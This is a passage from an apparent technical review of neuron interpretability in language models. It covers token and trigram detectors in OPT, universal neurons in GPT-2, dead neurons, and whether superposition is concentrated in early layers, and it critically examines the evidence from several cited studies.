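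A second obstacle is that a neuron may have other triggers too rare to show up clearly in a sample. Suppose a French neuron also responds to a phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens. A random sample of one million tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing the phrase, and even then the researchers would see one unusual activation among thousands on French text. This is a serious gap in the evidence because toy models predict that rare features are the most likely to share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues recommend examining the neuron's strongest activations in text collections unlikely to contain French.

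A high F1 score cannot rule out such triggers. The neuron for titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 even though most of its activations were on section titles. The score would have been just as high if those activations had been on something unrelated and equally rare among the negative examples.

Systematic tests have found that plausible descriptions of neurons are often wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. From about 300,000 described neurons, they sampled 300 from the 0.6% with the highest scores. These neurons fired on 64% of the texts that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the texts they fired on matched. One neuron described as representing days of the week did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but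 did fire on one about the Declaration of Independence.

The high scores were misleading because each came from just ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose description is "year 2000 and 2001". Random texts rarely contain "2001", so the mistake would almost never lower the score. To find such errors, they generated texts that matched each description and searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neuron.

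Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the effects that their descriptions imply. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in this way. Neurons selected by how closely their activations matched the concept did have such effects, but only when hundreds were changed together.

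This test is stricter than an ablation, because a neuron can contribute to a prediction without determining it. The German neuron in Pythia lowers the loss on German text, but the ablation does not show that activating it would make the model switch from English to German. Huang and colleagues also studied a different kind of concept, such as numbers, verbs and places rather than the language of a text, and used a model about twenty times larger than the smallest Pythia. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that groups of neurons controlled behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects.

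## Do common words and n-grams get their own neurons?

Some common words get their own neurons, at least in the early layers of the models that researchers have examined. The evidence comes from two catalogues that started from all the neurons in a model. Probing, by contrast, only finds neurons for features that researchers have thought of and labelled. But the catalogues also contain neurons that toy models give no reason to expect. Some detect a single token, although the model's input already identifies it. Others nearly duplicate one another, and many never fire.

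### Token detectors in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied models from Meta's OPT family with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either zero or positive, and they recorded only whether each neuron fired, meaning its activation was positive. For most of the analysis they used over 5 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, mathematics problems and computer code.

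They count a neuron as a token detector if it passes three tests:

1. At most five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. The neuron fires on at least 95% of the occurrences of one or more of these tokens. The others drop out.
3. The tokens that remain still account for at least 95% of its activations.

Suppose that of a neuron's 1,000 activations, 600 are on "title", 370 are on "Title" and 30 are on other tokens. It passes the first test because two tokens account for 97% of its activations. If it fires on nearly every "title" but on only half of the occurrences of "Title", the second test excludes "Title". The neuron then fails the third test, because "title" alone accounts for only 60% of its activations. Since it fires on some occurrences of "Title" but not others, something besides the current token must affect whether it fires.

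A neuron that passes has a precision and recall of about 0.95 or more in ordinary text. This standard is much stricter than a high F1 score on a probing dataset, which a neuron can reach even if most of its activations have other causes. A neuron that passes can still respond to a few other rare triggers, since up to 5% of its activations can be on anything.

The model with 66 billion parameters has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word. For example, a neuron in layer 5 fires on "weather" whether or not it is capitalized or preceded by a space, and one in layer 10 fires on "school", "schools" and "schooling". Token detectors are a small minority of the model's neurons, since each layer has more than 35,000 neurons. Together they cover over 10,000 tokens, which would be about a fifth of a typical vocabulary of 50,000. No layer covers more than 1,500 tokens, and each layer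 mostly covers tokens that earlier layers do not.

Smaller models have fewer detectors, and the number rises and then falls across their layers. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer on.

According to toy models, single tokens should be ideal candidates for shared neurons because they are binary and mutually exclusive, with exactly one token at each position in a text. Some words have their own neurons anyway, which suggests that frequency or importance can outweigh these advantages. Voita and colleagues give only common words as examples, but they did not compare how often tokens with and without detectors occur, so this explanation remains a guess.

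Many of the detectors seem to remove information about the word they detect. Voita and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for each possible next token to find out how the neuron affects the model's predictions. One neuron that detects "school" raises the probability of "girl", "boy" and "district", which could follow the word, and lowers the probability of "school" and its variants. For over 80% of the token detectors, the output weights point away from the vectors for the tokens that activate the neuron.

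This makes sense because the residual stream starts out representing the current word, such as "school", and must end up representing a prediction of the next one. These neurons explicitly subtract the current word, whereas researchers had assumed it was gradually obscured by later additions. In the toy models, a feature gets a neuron so that the network can represent it. A neuron that erases a word does not fit this description well, though the model still has to detect the word first.

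### Trigrams and positions

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect trigrams. The tests are the same, except that a neuron may respond to up to 50 trigrams. Larger models have more of these detectors, and the number of trigrams they cover jumps at 30 billion parameters. As with single tokens, each layer mostly covers trigrams that earlier layers do not.

These results are weak evidence that any trigram has its own neuron, because the 50 trigrams need not have anything in common. The definition also includes neurons that ignore the first two tokens. For example, a token that occurs once in 100,000 tokens occurs about 50 times in 5 million, so at most about 50 different trigrams can end with it. A neuron that detects only this token would therefore count as a trigram detector.

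The compound-word neurons in Pythia would fail these tests, because they respond to many different n-grams. The two studies used different models and methods, so we cannot tell whether OPT has fewer such neurons or whether they fall outside the catalogue's categories.

Some neurons in OPT respond to the position in the text, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the text. Their patterns are shifted relative to one another so that together they cover every position, and none is redundant. When Voita and colleagues trained a model of the same size without giving it any information about position, it still developed position neurons, but none oscillated in this way.

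### Neurons with counterparts in other models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, instead looked for universal neurons, which have close counterparts in models trained from different random starting weights. They expected these neurons to be monosemantic more often than others, because if training happens to pack several unrelated features into one neuron, another training run would probably pack them differently.

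"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" studied five copies of GPT2-medium and five of GPT2-small that differ only in their random seed. For each neuron in one copy, it calculated the correlation between that neuron's activations and those of every neuron in the other four copies of the same size, over 100 million tokens from the Pile. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relationship between them.

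A high correlation alone would not show that two models have the same neuron. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match may be good by chance, or because many neurons partly track the same broad property of the text. The researchers therefore also mixed the activations in each layer with a matrix of random numbers, as in the test of the neuron axes for compound words, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models:

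excessᵢ = average over models m of (highest correlation of i with a neuron in m − highest correlation of i with a random mixture in m)

For example, if a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.80, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90, their average is 0.85. If its best matches among the random mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.60.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they note that there is no principled threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. They report this share as 1.23%, but the counts give 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Those two models both have 36,864 neurons, so something other than size must contribute to the difference.

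Neurons with a close counterpart in one model usually had one in all the others. For the universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the best match in the most similar model exceeded the best match in the least similar one by only 0.105 on average. Counterparts also tended to be at similar depths, which suggests that layers specialize similarly in each training run.

### What universal neurons respond to

To sort the universal neurons, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token by whether it has some property, such as containing a digit. They then calculated how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains:

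explained share = 1 − [(1 − β) × variance on tokens without the property + β × variance on tokens with it] / total variance

Here β is the fraction of tokens with the property. If a neuron's activation is always 1 on tokens with a digit and 0 on all others, the variance within each group is zero, so the share is 1. If digits don't affect the neuron's activation, the share is 0. They used these tests and their own inspection to identify the following families.

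| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | a particular word or piece of a word | mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | a single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | a subgroup of the unigram neurons |
| Previous token | a property of the token before, such as containing a comma | most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | the distance from the beginning of the text | layers 0 to 2 |
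| Syntax | negation, plurals or verb forms | throughout the model |
| Topic | places in Canada, medical text or text in other languages | not tied to one depth in the description |

Unigram neurons were the most common. Many respond to frequent words such as "on", which the tokenizer encodes as one of four tokens, depending on capitalization and whether a space comes before it. Alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters.

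The method probably favours neurons for common words and n-grams. Automatic tests can easily recognize a neuron for "on", but there is no simple list of topics to test for, and Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues say that their tests leave many interpretable neurons uncategorized. The random baseline may also count against topic neurons. If whether the text is in English affects a whole layer, even random mixtures of its neurons will correlate fairly well with the language. A neuron for non-English text with a correlation of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.45 would miss the threshold.

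*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models trained from different seeds also converge faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare tokens and content words. If the same is true of neurons, a search for universal neurons will find those for common words first, whether or not rarer features have neurons of their own.

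Some universal neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. In the later layers of GPT2-medium, some neurons raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. One neuron in the last layer has large output weights but hardly favours any token over another. When Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues fixed its activation at high values, the model's predictions became less certain, but the ranking of the tokens stayed mostly the same. Neither the toy models nor the definition of a dedicated neuron covers this role, since the neuron does not seem to represent a property of the input.

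### Can a universal neuron be polysemantic?

The activations of universal neurons look like those of monosemantic neurons. Before the activation function, they are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as we would expect of a neuron that waits for one feature. The values of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, which could result from adding up many small influences. (Universal neurons also tend to have large weights and strongly negative biases.)

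However, a correlation mostly reflects a neuron's frequent and strong activations, so it can be high even when two neurons have different rare triggers. Suppose two neurons in different models both fire at strength 1 on a word that makes up 1% of all tokens. Each also fires at strength 1 on a set of rare phrases that makes up 0.1% of tokens, and the two sets don't overlap. The correlation between the neurons is still 0.91. If each set made up 0.5% of tokens, a third of each neuron's activations would be on phrases that don't activate the other, and the correlation would still be 0.66. Both pairs could pass the threshold if their baselines were low.

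Two models might also learn the same polysemantic neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and training data, so the features had the same frequencies and co-occurred equally often in every run. If these statistics determine which features can share a neuron without raising the loss much, some combinations could recur across models.

A neuron with no counterpart in another model may still be monosemantic. One model might have a single neuron for words in capitals, while another has separate neurons for abbreviations and for shouting. All three would be monosemantic, but the correlations between them could be too low for them to count as counterparts. The 1% to 4% figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of monosemantic neurons.

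### When universal neurons appear and what they contribute

Most universal neurons in GPT2-small appear in the first quarter of training. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared the five copies after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, using 5 million tokens of text. They compared the models in pairs and averaged the results, so their figures differ somewhat from the earlier ones. The table lists the share of neurons that count as universal at three thresholds for excess correlation.

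| Training steps | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share depends far more on the threshold than on the amount of training. The first measurement came too late to show when in the first quarter of training these neurons emerged, or whether they emerged suddenly, as the German neurons in Pythia seem to have.

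Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was over 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. So the neurons that the earlier study catalogued at the end of training are probably not a temporary coincidence.

Nandan and colleagues then set all the universal neurons to zero at once, which substantially changed the model's predictions and raised its loss. Removing the non-universal neurons had little effect. This comparison is hard to interpret because they describe the second group both as controls and as all the non-universal neurons. If it contained about 95% of the neurons, the model would hardly need most of its MLP layers, a surprising result that would need to be replicated. If it was a smaller sample, the result only shows that universal neurons matter more than typical neurons, which we would expect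 from their larger weights.

In an experiment that removed the universal neurons one layer at a time, removing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Unigram neurons are also most common in that layer, at least in GPT2-medium. The experiment did not test each family of neurons separately, but it suggests that later layers depend on the output of neurons for single words.

### Words that the input already identifies

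A neuron for a single word has no obvious use. A model starts by placing a vector for the current token, called its embedding, in the residual stream, where later layers can read it. A neuron that fires with the same strength whenever the token occurs adds the same vector each time. The embedding could include that vector instead, leaving the neuron free for something else. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues make the same point about position neurons in GPT-2, which also starts with a vector for each position.

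In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues suggested that particular prefixes and suffixes lack their own neurons because the embedding already contains them. Small sets of neurons did poorly at detecting these affixes, although a probe that read the whole layer was fairly accurate.

Unigram neurons weaken this explanation, because the token's identity is also in the embedding. So do features such as whether a token contains a digit or is written in capitals. These also depend only on the token, yet Gurnee and colleagues did not list them among the failures in their 2023 study. The smallest models even seemed to need fewer neurons than the larger ones for some of the simplest of these features. GPT-2's alphabet neurons are an even closer comparison, because responding to tokens that begin with a certain letter is much like detecting a prefix.

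A particular prefix or suffix may instead be too unimportant to get its own neuron. Knowing that a word ends in "-ing" helps predict what comes next, but much of this benefit may come from knowing that the word is a verb, which the model can represent separately. Nobody has measured how much either feature lowers the loss, so this explanation is also untested.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggest that unigram neurons create an "extended" embedding with a higher capacity than the original. This would explain why the neurons are in the first layers, but not why the model needs more than one vector per token. One reason could be weight tying, which means that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. The vector for "weather" must therefore both represent "weather" as the current word and help predict it as the next word. Unigram neurons could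 add information that helps represent the current word but would interfere with predicting the next one if it were in the original vector.

An experiment in *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one part of GPT2-small, supports this idea. The researchers subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. The average loss on 3,000 documents went from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did no worse without the embedding. By that point, the first layer had apparently written a full replacement for it. However, the experiment tested the first layer as a whole, so the replacement could be spread over all its neurons.

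*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one with tied and one with separate input and output embedding matrices. The researchers trained a simple translator to predict the model's final output from its state at each layer. At the input, the translator's predictions differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied model. This gap began to narrow only after the early layers. Tied embeddings therefore seem to be a worse starting point, which the early layers have to make up for.

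If weight tying is the main reason for unigram neurons, models without it should have fewer of them. Pythia has separate matrices, and the search for prefixes and suffixes failed in that family, so this explanation would reconcile the two studies. But the examples of neuron families that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues show all come from GPT-2, so we cannot tell from them whether unigram neurons are rarer in Pythia.

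The token detectors in OPT suggest another reason. Early layers need information about the current word, but by the end of the model a prediction must replace it. A neuron in layer 10 can remove the word, which the embedding that supplied it at the start cannot do. This explanation fits the detectors that point away from their own tokens, but it requires only that some neurons detect each word, not that any of them be dedicated to it.

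### Near-duplicate neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found many universal neurons in GPT-2 that seem to duplicate each other. Several neurons often respond to the same word, and 105 respond to the marker at the beginning of a sequence. In the toy models, a network short of neurons should not use several for the same feature, because one neuron with larger output weights should be able to replace two identical ones.

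Some of these neurons differ in ways that a test for a single n-gram doesn't detect. Neurons for "an", for example, can respond differently depending on whether "an" is a word by itself, begins a longer word or occurs inside one, as in "Gigantism". They may therefore represent narrower features than "an" in general.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues offer five possible explanations for the rest. The first is that weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights during training, might lead a model to spread its computation over several neurons. But this effect seems weak. Suppose the squared input weights of a neuron add up to 1, and so do its squared output weights, for a total penalty of 2. Two copies, each with the same input weights and half the output weights, would produce the same result with a penalty of 2 × (1 + ¼) = 2.5. In a ReLU network, rescaling the weights of both copies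 could bring the total back down to 2, but that only matches the penalty for the single neuron.

Another candidate is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some numbers to zero. GPT-2 applies it to the output of the MLP layer, after the contributions of all neurons have been added together, so a second copy of a neuron would give no protection. A copy would be a useful backup if dropout switched off individual neurons instead.

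Duplicates may also be left over from an earlier stage of training. In Pythia, most of the neurons that could identify German early on soon stopped doing so, and a duplicate might similarly lose its original function without gaining a new one. Nandan and colleagues showed through ablations that universal neurons as a group still matter late in training, but they did not test the duplicates separately, so some of these could be useless.

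The fourth explanation is that the neurons all respond to one common feature, but each also responds to a different set of rare features. The fifth is that they form an ensemble, with each neuron estimating the same thing with some independent error. Averaging four such neurons with errors of equal size halves the typical error. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found several neurons that lower the probability of a year as the next token and others that raise it. Those that lower it fire far more often when the next token is a year. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the neurons jointly adjust how likely a year is.

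They favour these last two explanations because exact copies should have matching input and output weights, and very few neurons have nearly identical weights. But we cannot tell from the weights which of the two is right, and both may be. Duplicate neurons for a common word could work like the shared neurons that together identify "social security", and the rare extra features could be the source of the independent errors.

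In that case, the duplicates would be evidence for superposition, not against it. They also wouldn't be dedicated neurons, even though each looks like one in a catalogue. To test this, researchers would have to remove the common word from the data and compare what else activates each neuron in the group. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Neurons that never fire

Dead neurons are the hardest finding to reconcile with a shortage of neurons. Voita and colleagues call a neuron dead if it never fires on a large and varied collection of text, in their case over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons are dead. Larger models have more dead neurons, and their living neurons fire less often. All the dead neurons are in the first half of the network, and the living neurons fire least often in the layers with the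 most dead ones.

Some of these neurons may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. If a phrase occurs once in 20 million tokens on average, a random sample of 20 million tokens has a 37% chance of missing it. The phrase would still have appeared about 9,000 times in OPT's 180 billion tokens of training text. But this explanation would be just as hard to reconcile with the toy account, which predicts that rare features share neurons, because a neuron that fires once in 20 million tokens cannot also respond to anything common.

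Voita and colleagues argue that early layers have few features to represent relative to their number of neurons, because these layers mainly recognize words and short phrases, which are limited in number, while later layers handle a much wider range of meanings. If so, a large model could give many words their own neurons, with neurons left over. The argument is weakest for phrases, since even the earlier rough figure of 250,000 useful bigrams is several times the number of neurons in a layer of the 66-billion-parameter model.

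Dead neurons may instead be an accident of training. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so if a neuron's input is negative on every token, small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, and training has no signal to revive it. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) cites earlier work that linked the rate at which ReLU neurons die to the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer in which about 30% of the neurons were no longer in use after the first tenth of training. The researchers disabled these neurons and completed the rest of training without them. A model can therefore lose neurons long before it has finished learning which features are useful.

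Rnj-1, a newer open-weight model, shows a similar pattern. According to *Aurora* (2026), a large share of the neurons in its early layers are dead, but beyond layer ten the share is consistently below 0.1%. Over 99% of the dead neurons were dead on all the datasets tested, which included code, mathematics and ordinary prose. If many of them responded only to rare patterns in code, for example, more should have activated on code. *Aurora* links the dead neurons to Muon, a recent training algorithm that can update the neurons of a layer unevenly. OPT is older than Muon, so its dead neurons must have a different cause.

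Small design choices can also affect early neurons. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons, and its early neurons respond to a wider range of tokens than those of the other models. Unlike them, it applies normalization after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. It would be strange for this change to eliminate dead neurons if they simply reflected how few features the early layers need.

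This evidence doesn't directly show that any single model has too few neurons and also leaves some of them dead. The best evidence of shared neurons comes from Pythia, whose GELU neurons rarely output exactly zero, so the definition of a dead neuron that Voita and colleagues used for OPT doesn't apply. Still, dead neurons are a reason to be careful with predictions from toy models. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues kept only the best of every 1,000 toy networks. Developers usually train a large language model only once, and it may divide up its neurons much less efficiently than the best possible model would.

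## Is superposition concentrated in the early layers?

The early layers of language models contain many shared neurons, but whether they contain more than later layers is less certain. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, the first quarter is layers 0 to 3, and these layers contain the neurons that jointly identify "social security".

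The probing results alone don't establish a difference in superposition between layers. Probing identifies the neurons that best predict a chosen feature, so a middle layer with a few dedicated neurons for French or Go could still have thousands of polysemantic ones. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues chose by index, without a probe, were all in layer 1.

Their main evidence about whole layers is that neurons in early layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, a pattern they derive from an idealized network.

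### Features on a circle

Suppose a network has to store n features in two dimensions and then recover them exactly. Exactly one feature is present at a time, as with n-grams of a fixed length. Gurnee and colleagues space the directions of the features evenly around a circle of radius α:

wᵢ = (α cos(2πi/n), α sin(2πi/n))

One ReLU neuron reads out each feature. Neuron j has input weights wⱼ and a bias b, so when feature i is present, its activation is

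aⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + b) = ReLU(α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b)

This should be 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. A neuron's own feature gives it an input of α² + b. The strongest interference comes from the two neighbours on the circle, which give it an input of α² cos(2π/n) + b. With the smallest radius that works, the first of these inputs is exactly 1 and the second exactly 0. Solving the two equations gives

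α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With six features, neighbouring features are 60 degrees apart and the cosine between them is 0.5, so α² = 2 and b = −1. A neuron's own feature then produces ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, and a neighbouring feature produces ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. With twelve features, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so α² ≈ 7.46 and b ≈ −6.46. Fitting more features around the circle therefore requires larger weights and a more negative bias.

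Gurnee and colleagues measure the pattern by multiplying the bias, b, by the length of the input weight vector, ‖w‖, which equals α in this construction. The formula they print for this product, cos(2π/n)/(cos(2π/n) − 1), equals b alone. Multiplying it by α corrects the values and doesn't change the trend.

| Features in two dimensions | α² | b | b‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | −1.41 |
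| 12 | 7.46 | −6.46 | −17.7 |
| 100 | 507 | −506 | about −11,400 |

The first row shows that superposition does not always produce the pattern. Four features in two dimensions form two opposite pairs, and ReLU removes all the interference without any bias. Gurnee and colleagues add that superposition of features that are less binary or less exclusive than n-grams may involve other mechanisms, which might barely affect the weights. A weak pattern in later layers is therefore poor evidence that those layers have little superposition.

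### The weights of the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues calculated b‖w‖ for every neuron in all seven Pythia models. Strongly negative values were mostly in the early layers, as the construction predicts if these layers use more superposition. Gurnee and colleagues call the difference striking but show it only in plots, without reporting its size. The agreement between the seven models is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the models share an architecture and saw the same training data in the same order.

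The product b‖w‖ also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, we can double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights without changing what it contributes, but the product becomes four times as large. GELU behaves almost the same way for large inputs. The ratio b/‖w‖ would avoid this problem, and it also becomes more negative as features are added to the circle, from −0.71 for six features to −2.37 for twelve. If the ratio differed between layers in the same way as the product, scale could not explain the difference.

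A neuron that detects only one bigram also needs a negative bias, so that it doesn't fire on either word alone. The "Eiffel Tower" neuron described earlier has two input weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the product of its input weight norm and bias is −1.41, the same as for six features on a circle. Early layers join tokens into phrases, so they may have negative biases simply because they compute many logical ANDs.

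If such a neuron also detects a second phrase, it needs two more input weights of 1. The product then changes from −1.41 to −2 and the ratio from −0.71 to −0.5. In this simple case, sharing a neuron makes the pattern stronger as measured by the product but weaker as measured by the ratio.

### Dedicated neurons with the same weights

A more serious problem is that every neuron in the circle construction is monosemantic, since there are n neurons for n features and each fires for only one. The superposition is in the two dimensions that the neurons read from. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the construction describes superposition in the residual stream, not among neurons. They still consider the pattern suggestive evidence of shared neurons because they expect neurons to remove interference in the same way when features outnumber them, and they think more superposition in the stream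 plausibly goes with more superposition among the neurons. They did not test either assumption.

The MLP neurons in layer 0 of the Pythia models receive only the current token, so they cannot detect n-grams. But exactly one of about 50,000 tokens is present at each position, and the residual stream of the smallest model has only 512 dimensions, or about one for every 100 tokens. A neuron that responds to only one word therefore has to suppress interference from many others, and may need large weights and a strongly negative bias even if it is dedicated to that word. GPT-2 has many single-word neurons in its first two layers. The smallest Pythia model has six layers, so layer 0 makes up most of the first quarter, where superposition is supposedly concentrated.

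In their 2024 study of universal neurons, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found the same pattern but interpreted it differently. They ranked the neurons of GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M within each layer. Universal neurons typically had larger weights and more negative biases, and they fired less often. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, the researchers took the large weights as a sign that these neurons are important. They also thought the activations looked monosemantic.

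The two studies do not contradict each other, because one compares layers and the other compares neurons within a layer. For example, b‖w‖ could typically be −10 in layer 1 and −1 in layer 10, but −15 and −2 for the universal neurons in those layers. Values would then be more negative in the early layer overall, and more negative for universal neurons than is typical in either layer. The studies also measured weight size differently, since the later one included the output weights. But if strongly negative values can occur in both shared and dedicated neurons, they cannot identify superposition by themselves.

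Large weights can have other causes too. Most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT2-medium respond to the marker at the beginning of a sequence, and another is the last-layer neuron that seems to adjust the model's certainty.

Not all early neurons are detectors that rarely fire. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the first quarter of the layers, that are active on a very large share of tokens. Almost all of these neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they partly cancel the pattern that activates them. They have no close counterparts in other models, and the researchers do not fully understand them.

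### Other measures by depth

Researchers have since tried to measure superposition from activations instead of weights. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer represents. They calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many samples of text, and from these shares the number of effective features:

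F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 4 if four latents each have a quarter of the total, but only about 1.2 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must overlap. In 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

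In the smallest Pythia model, the number of effective features peaked in MLP layer 1, fell in the middle layers, rose again and fell at the end. The early peak supports the 2023 claim, since layer 1 is the first layer where the MLP can detect n-grams. The second rise does not fit a simple split with more superposition in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. Bereska and colleagues describe the result as exploratory, and it comes from only one model.

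It is also unclear whether the result is about neurons. Bereska and colleagues report both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for layer 1, and describe the larger figure as 20 times the number of neurons. But the layer has 2,048 neurons, so 10,000 is only about five times as many. It is about 20 times the 512 dimensions of the residual stream, which suggests that they measured the layer's output and not its neurons.

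The measure also gives little weight to rare features, which toy models predict are the most likely to share neurons. About 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes in layer 1, several times the number of effective features. A layer could represent thousands more phrases without changing F much.

Sparse autoencoders can also make untrained networks look as if they use superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that passing word vectors and the token embeddings of Pythia models through a two-layer MLP with random weights made them easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct from a few latents. This is what we would expect if superposition had increased, so differences between layers could come partly from the architecture. Repeating the measurement of effective features on an untrained copy of the same model would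 show how much.

A different problem affects measures that treat any overlap between the neurons for two meanings as superposition. A neuron that fires for both a financial bank and a river bank may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They tested 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, including three Pythia models. Their lexical contribution ratio is

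R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

where each term is the average similarity of the activations. R is 0 if words and meanings contribute equally, and 1 if only the word matters.

In all nine models, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. Across the layers of GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29. If the two contributions add up, as Ait Hou and Hwa found to be approximately true, the shared word accounts for (1 + R)/2 of the total, which falls from 87% to about 65%. Measures based on overlap may therefore overstate superposition most in early layers, and so exaggerate the difference between early and late layers.

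This does not explain the compound-word neurons, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" share no words. The correction also seems modest. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score, they reclassified about 10% of the neurons it had flagged in GPT-2, averaged over layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 neurons that most reliably detected each word.

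In image networks, later layers seem to be more polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues noted this for InceptionV1, an image classifier, and attributed it to later layers representing rarer features. Floppy ears, for example, are less common in images than edges at a particular angle. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) reports a similar trend in the channels of an image network, which are roughly the counterpart of neurons. The median polysemanticity score in the fourth group of layers was above the 75th percentile of the third.

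If features share neurons because they are rare, depth matters only because it affects which features a layer represents. In language models, the first layers represent rare features such as particular words and n-grams, but later layers also represent rare people, places and facts. Voita and colleagues even argued from the dead neurons in OPT that early layers have few features for their size. We therefore cannot predict from rarity alone which layers of a language model should have the most features sharing neurons.

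### How to separate shared neurons from crowded inputs

The weight pattern could mean that early neurons each detect many features, or that they read from a crowded residual stream. To find out, researchers could compare layers directly by choosing neurons at random from each one, sampling their weak and strong activations in ordinary text, and counting the unrelated things that activate them. Within a layer, the neurons with the strongest weight pattern should have the most unrelated triggers if the pattern comes from neurons detecting many features, and the fewest if it comes from dedicated neurons that suppress interference. The universal neurons are only weak evidence for the second outcome, because they may have rare triggers that a correlation between models would not reveal.

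Another test would be to train models with different ratios of neurons per layer to residual stream dimensions. The existing Pythia models are unsuitable because this ratio is always four. If the pattern arises because features share neurons, adding neurons without widening the stream should weaken it. If crowding in the stream is the cause, widening the stream should weaken the pattern, and adding neurons should have much less effect.

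Neurons in layer 0 of Pythia depend only on the current token, so researchers could run all of the roughly 50,000 tokens through the layer and list everything that activates each neuron. If the neurons with the largest weights and most negative biases each respond to variants of a single word, the pattern in that layer comes from reading crowded embeddings, but if they respond to many unrelated words, it comes at least partly from shared neurons.

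## Do larger models give more features their own neurons?

Based on toy models, Elhage and colleagues expected more features to have their own neurons in larger networks. But a larger network may also represent more features, so the share with their own neurons would not necessarily rise.

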